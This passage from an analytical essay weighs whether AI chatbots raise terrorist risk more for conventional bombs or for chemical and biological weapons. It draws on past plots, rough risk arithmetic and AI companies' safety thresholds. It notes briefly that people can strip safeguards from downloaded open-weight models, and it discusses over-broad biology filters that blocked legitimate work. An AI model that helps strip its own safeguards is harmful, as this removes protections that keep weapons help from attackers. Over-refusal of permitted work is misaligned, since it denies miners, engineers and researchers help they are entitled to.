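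Repeated help with the same step doesn't multiply in this way, because the total gain can't exceed that step's headroom. The evidence for large cumulative gains is also weak. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, participants who could consult AI for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the main task than those who couldn't. But the trial tested only part of Hadley's claim, because it used models from mid-2025 and its participants had no violent intentions that a chatbot could encourage.

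His other reply concerns open-weight models, whose safeguards people can remove after downloading them. The modified models are cheap, simple to use, adaptable and hard to detect, which are the qualities that skeptics say terrorists look for.

The reply is good, but it applies to the chatbot rather than the weapon. Making a chatbot free and private doesn't make a bomb quicker to build or more likely to explode, and an attacker with a truck may still prefer to use the truck. The most capable open-weight models are also too large for home computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal values that determine a model's answers. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier, because somebody could run such a model as a service for others. Users would then have to trust whoever ran it.

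Smaller or older models may be good enough for some purposes. Fishman argues that terrorists can accept less capable models because they can tolerate imprecise results. That seems plausible for weapons that people have documented for decades. It is less convincing for complex biological work, where even the best models still make serious mistakes.

### When money and scientists were not enough

Most of the bombers in the record had little money and no scientific training, so their failures may be a poor guide to how better equipped attackers would do. A few groups had money and scientific training, and they struggled too.

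Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had tens of thousands of followers, including scientists, and access to hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 1995 it released a nerve agent in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 13 people (19 according to Brobst). It also tried several times to spread biological agents, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. The cult rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid within days. With more time it might have killed more people, so the death toll is not an upper limit on what such a group could do.

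Al-Qaeda invested in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed that it could carry out a serious attack with such weapons. Before September 11, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had material for a nuclear bomb, which was almost certainly false. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of crude chemical bombs. The CIA officer who led the effort against these bombs said victims were dying from the explosions, not the chemical. The Islamic State later ruled more people than live in New York City and could tax them, yet its chemical weapons also remained crude.

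Money, territory and educated recruits evidently did not remove the practical obstacles. But these groups may have lacked the few specialists who knew how to do this particular work. An AI system that could do the specialists' work would provide expertise that none of the groups managed to buy.

Expertise alone may not be enough either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. In 2016, Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people with guns at a nightclub in Orlando.

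A lack of motive has probably limited the use of these weapons too. CSIS notes that most terrorist groups have shown little interest in biological weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, partly because an epidemic could kill their own supporters. Cults and people who hate society as a whole have less reason to hold back. If AI reduced the technical obstacles, the number of such people would matter much more than it has so far.

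### Where the comparison breaks down

The harm from a chemical weapon, like that from a bomb, depends on how much of it reaches a particular place. But a contagious disease can spread far beyond the attack, so the death tolls of past bombings are almost useless for estimating how many people it might kill.

The availability of other weapons also matters less for epidemics. An attacker whose bomb fails can often use a truck instead, but no truck or gun can cause as much harm as an epidemic can. If AI made a biological attack possible, nearly all the harm would be harm that the attacker could not have caused without AI.

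Several obstacles also apply to deadlier weapons. Fishman points out that an attacker with a design for a biological weapon still has to make, store and distribute it. The attacker also has to keep the work secret, and may find it harder to practice, because there is no simple way to find out whether a disease would cause an epidemic, whereas a gun maker can fire a test shot.

The long record of failure offers only limited reassurance. None of the 89 biological plots in START's older database caused as many as 100 casualties. If every plot had the same chance of doing so, the record is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of up to about 3 percent per plot. By the same reasoning, 35 years without a terrorist-made epidemic are consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 8 percent. The real chances are probably far lower, but the record can't establish how much lower.

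A small chance of harm can matter a great deal if the harm is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI raises the toll by a tenth, or 800 deaths. If an engineered epidemic would kill ten million people, AI would add the same expected harm by raising the yearly chance of that epidemic by one in 12,500. The 8 percent limit is about a thousand times larger than this increase, so we can't use past attacks to determine which danger AI would increase more.

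Righetti's estimates for biological attacks, though very uncertain, suggest that epidemics are a greater worry than conventional attacks. If AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, as in his hypothetical case, the average epidemic would have to kill only about 94,000 people to match the 800 extra deaths from conventional attacks.

Reasoning from the size of a possible disaster can justify almost anything, because a large enough disaster outweighs any ordinary harm even if someone made up its probability. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly out of fear that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. He had none, and around 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war that followed. Tests of whether AI helps people through particular steps are a better basis for a decision than the size of an imagined disaster or the absence of past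 ones.

### What the companies' safety policies cover

AI companies have set their strictest rules for cases where a single successful attack could do the most damage. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two capability thresholds for weapons, both covering chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recently trained scientists could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means in a world with no AI better than the best models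 of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each new release.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same overall judgment about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Its current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same system with different protections. Anyone can use Fable, which has biology safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

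OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but has no category for conventional explosives. OpenAI itself assigned the "High" rating for biology and chemistry, but the biosecurity group SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but finds no distinct step change in biological capability.

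In September 2025, Google's framework had a threshold for CBRN weapons but none for conventional ones. That August, Google had judged that its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's knowledge of some CBRN scenarios was enough to reach an early warning level. That judgment is out of date because Gemini has improved greatly since then.

The companies restrict help with explosives mainly through their general rules for users. Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with concerns outside its scaling policy. A usage rule forbids certain requests, while a capability threshold also commits the company to test what the model can do and to strengthen protections if the model reaches the threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's protections include automated filters, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

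These priorities don't necessarily match how models behave. Across the 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested, refusals were far more common for explosives than for improvised chemical weapons. Most of those models came from developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the result can't be used to judge those three companies' policies. But it does show that models can usually refuse to discuss a weapon even if it isn't on a list of catastrophic risks.

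### Should conventional attacks get equal weight?

Brobst wants AI companies to give conventional weapons about the same priority as CBRN weapons. He argues that conventional attacks are much more likely and already kill thousands of people a year, and that bombings have often been deadlier than the worst chemical attack by terrorists. He recommends that the companies hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, work with the police to find dangerous accounts, and strengthen safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. He also warns that a major attack involving AI could bring harsh regulation.

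Fishman argues that AI could change security as much by making weak attackers competent as by making strong ones extraordinary, and that small groups can have large political effects without killing on a huge scale. He suspects that AI companies emphasize dramatic threats partly because they want governments as customers and care how governments regulate them. Fishman discloses that he has an interest too, since he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. Hadley complains that unlikely catastrophes take money and attention away from harms that are already happening.

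The case for concentrating on mass-casualty weapons rests partly on how many people they could kill and partly on how much a chatbot's refusal could prevent. Someone refused help with a simple bomb can look for the same information elsewhere, so the refusal may prevent little. Refusing to fill the role of a biological weapons expert could prevent much more, because such experts are rare and the person may have nowhere else to go.

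Strong safeguards also hinder legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85 percent because too many were false alarms. It kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology. Equally broad filters for conventional weapons could obstruct miners, engineers, historians and people repairing farm machinery.

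Giving conventional weapons equal weight could mean several things, some more expensive than others. Testing whether a model helps people with these weapons is fairly cheap, and the Nigerian testimony is reason enough to do it, with experienced users as well as beginners. The most expensive protections, such as defending a model against theft by a well-funded group, are much easier to justify for weapons that could kill millions. A company could therefore adopt Brobst's proposals for specialists and testing without applying the same safeguards to every type of weapon.
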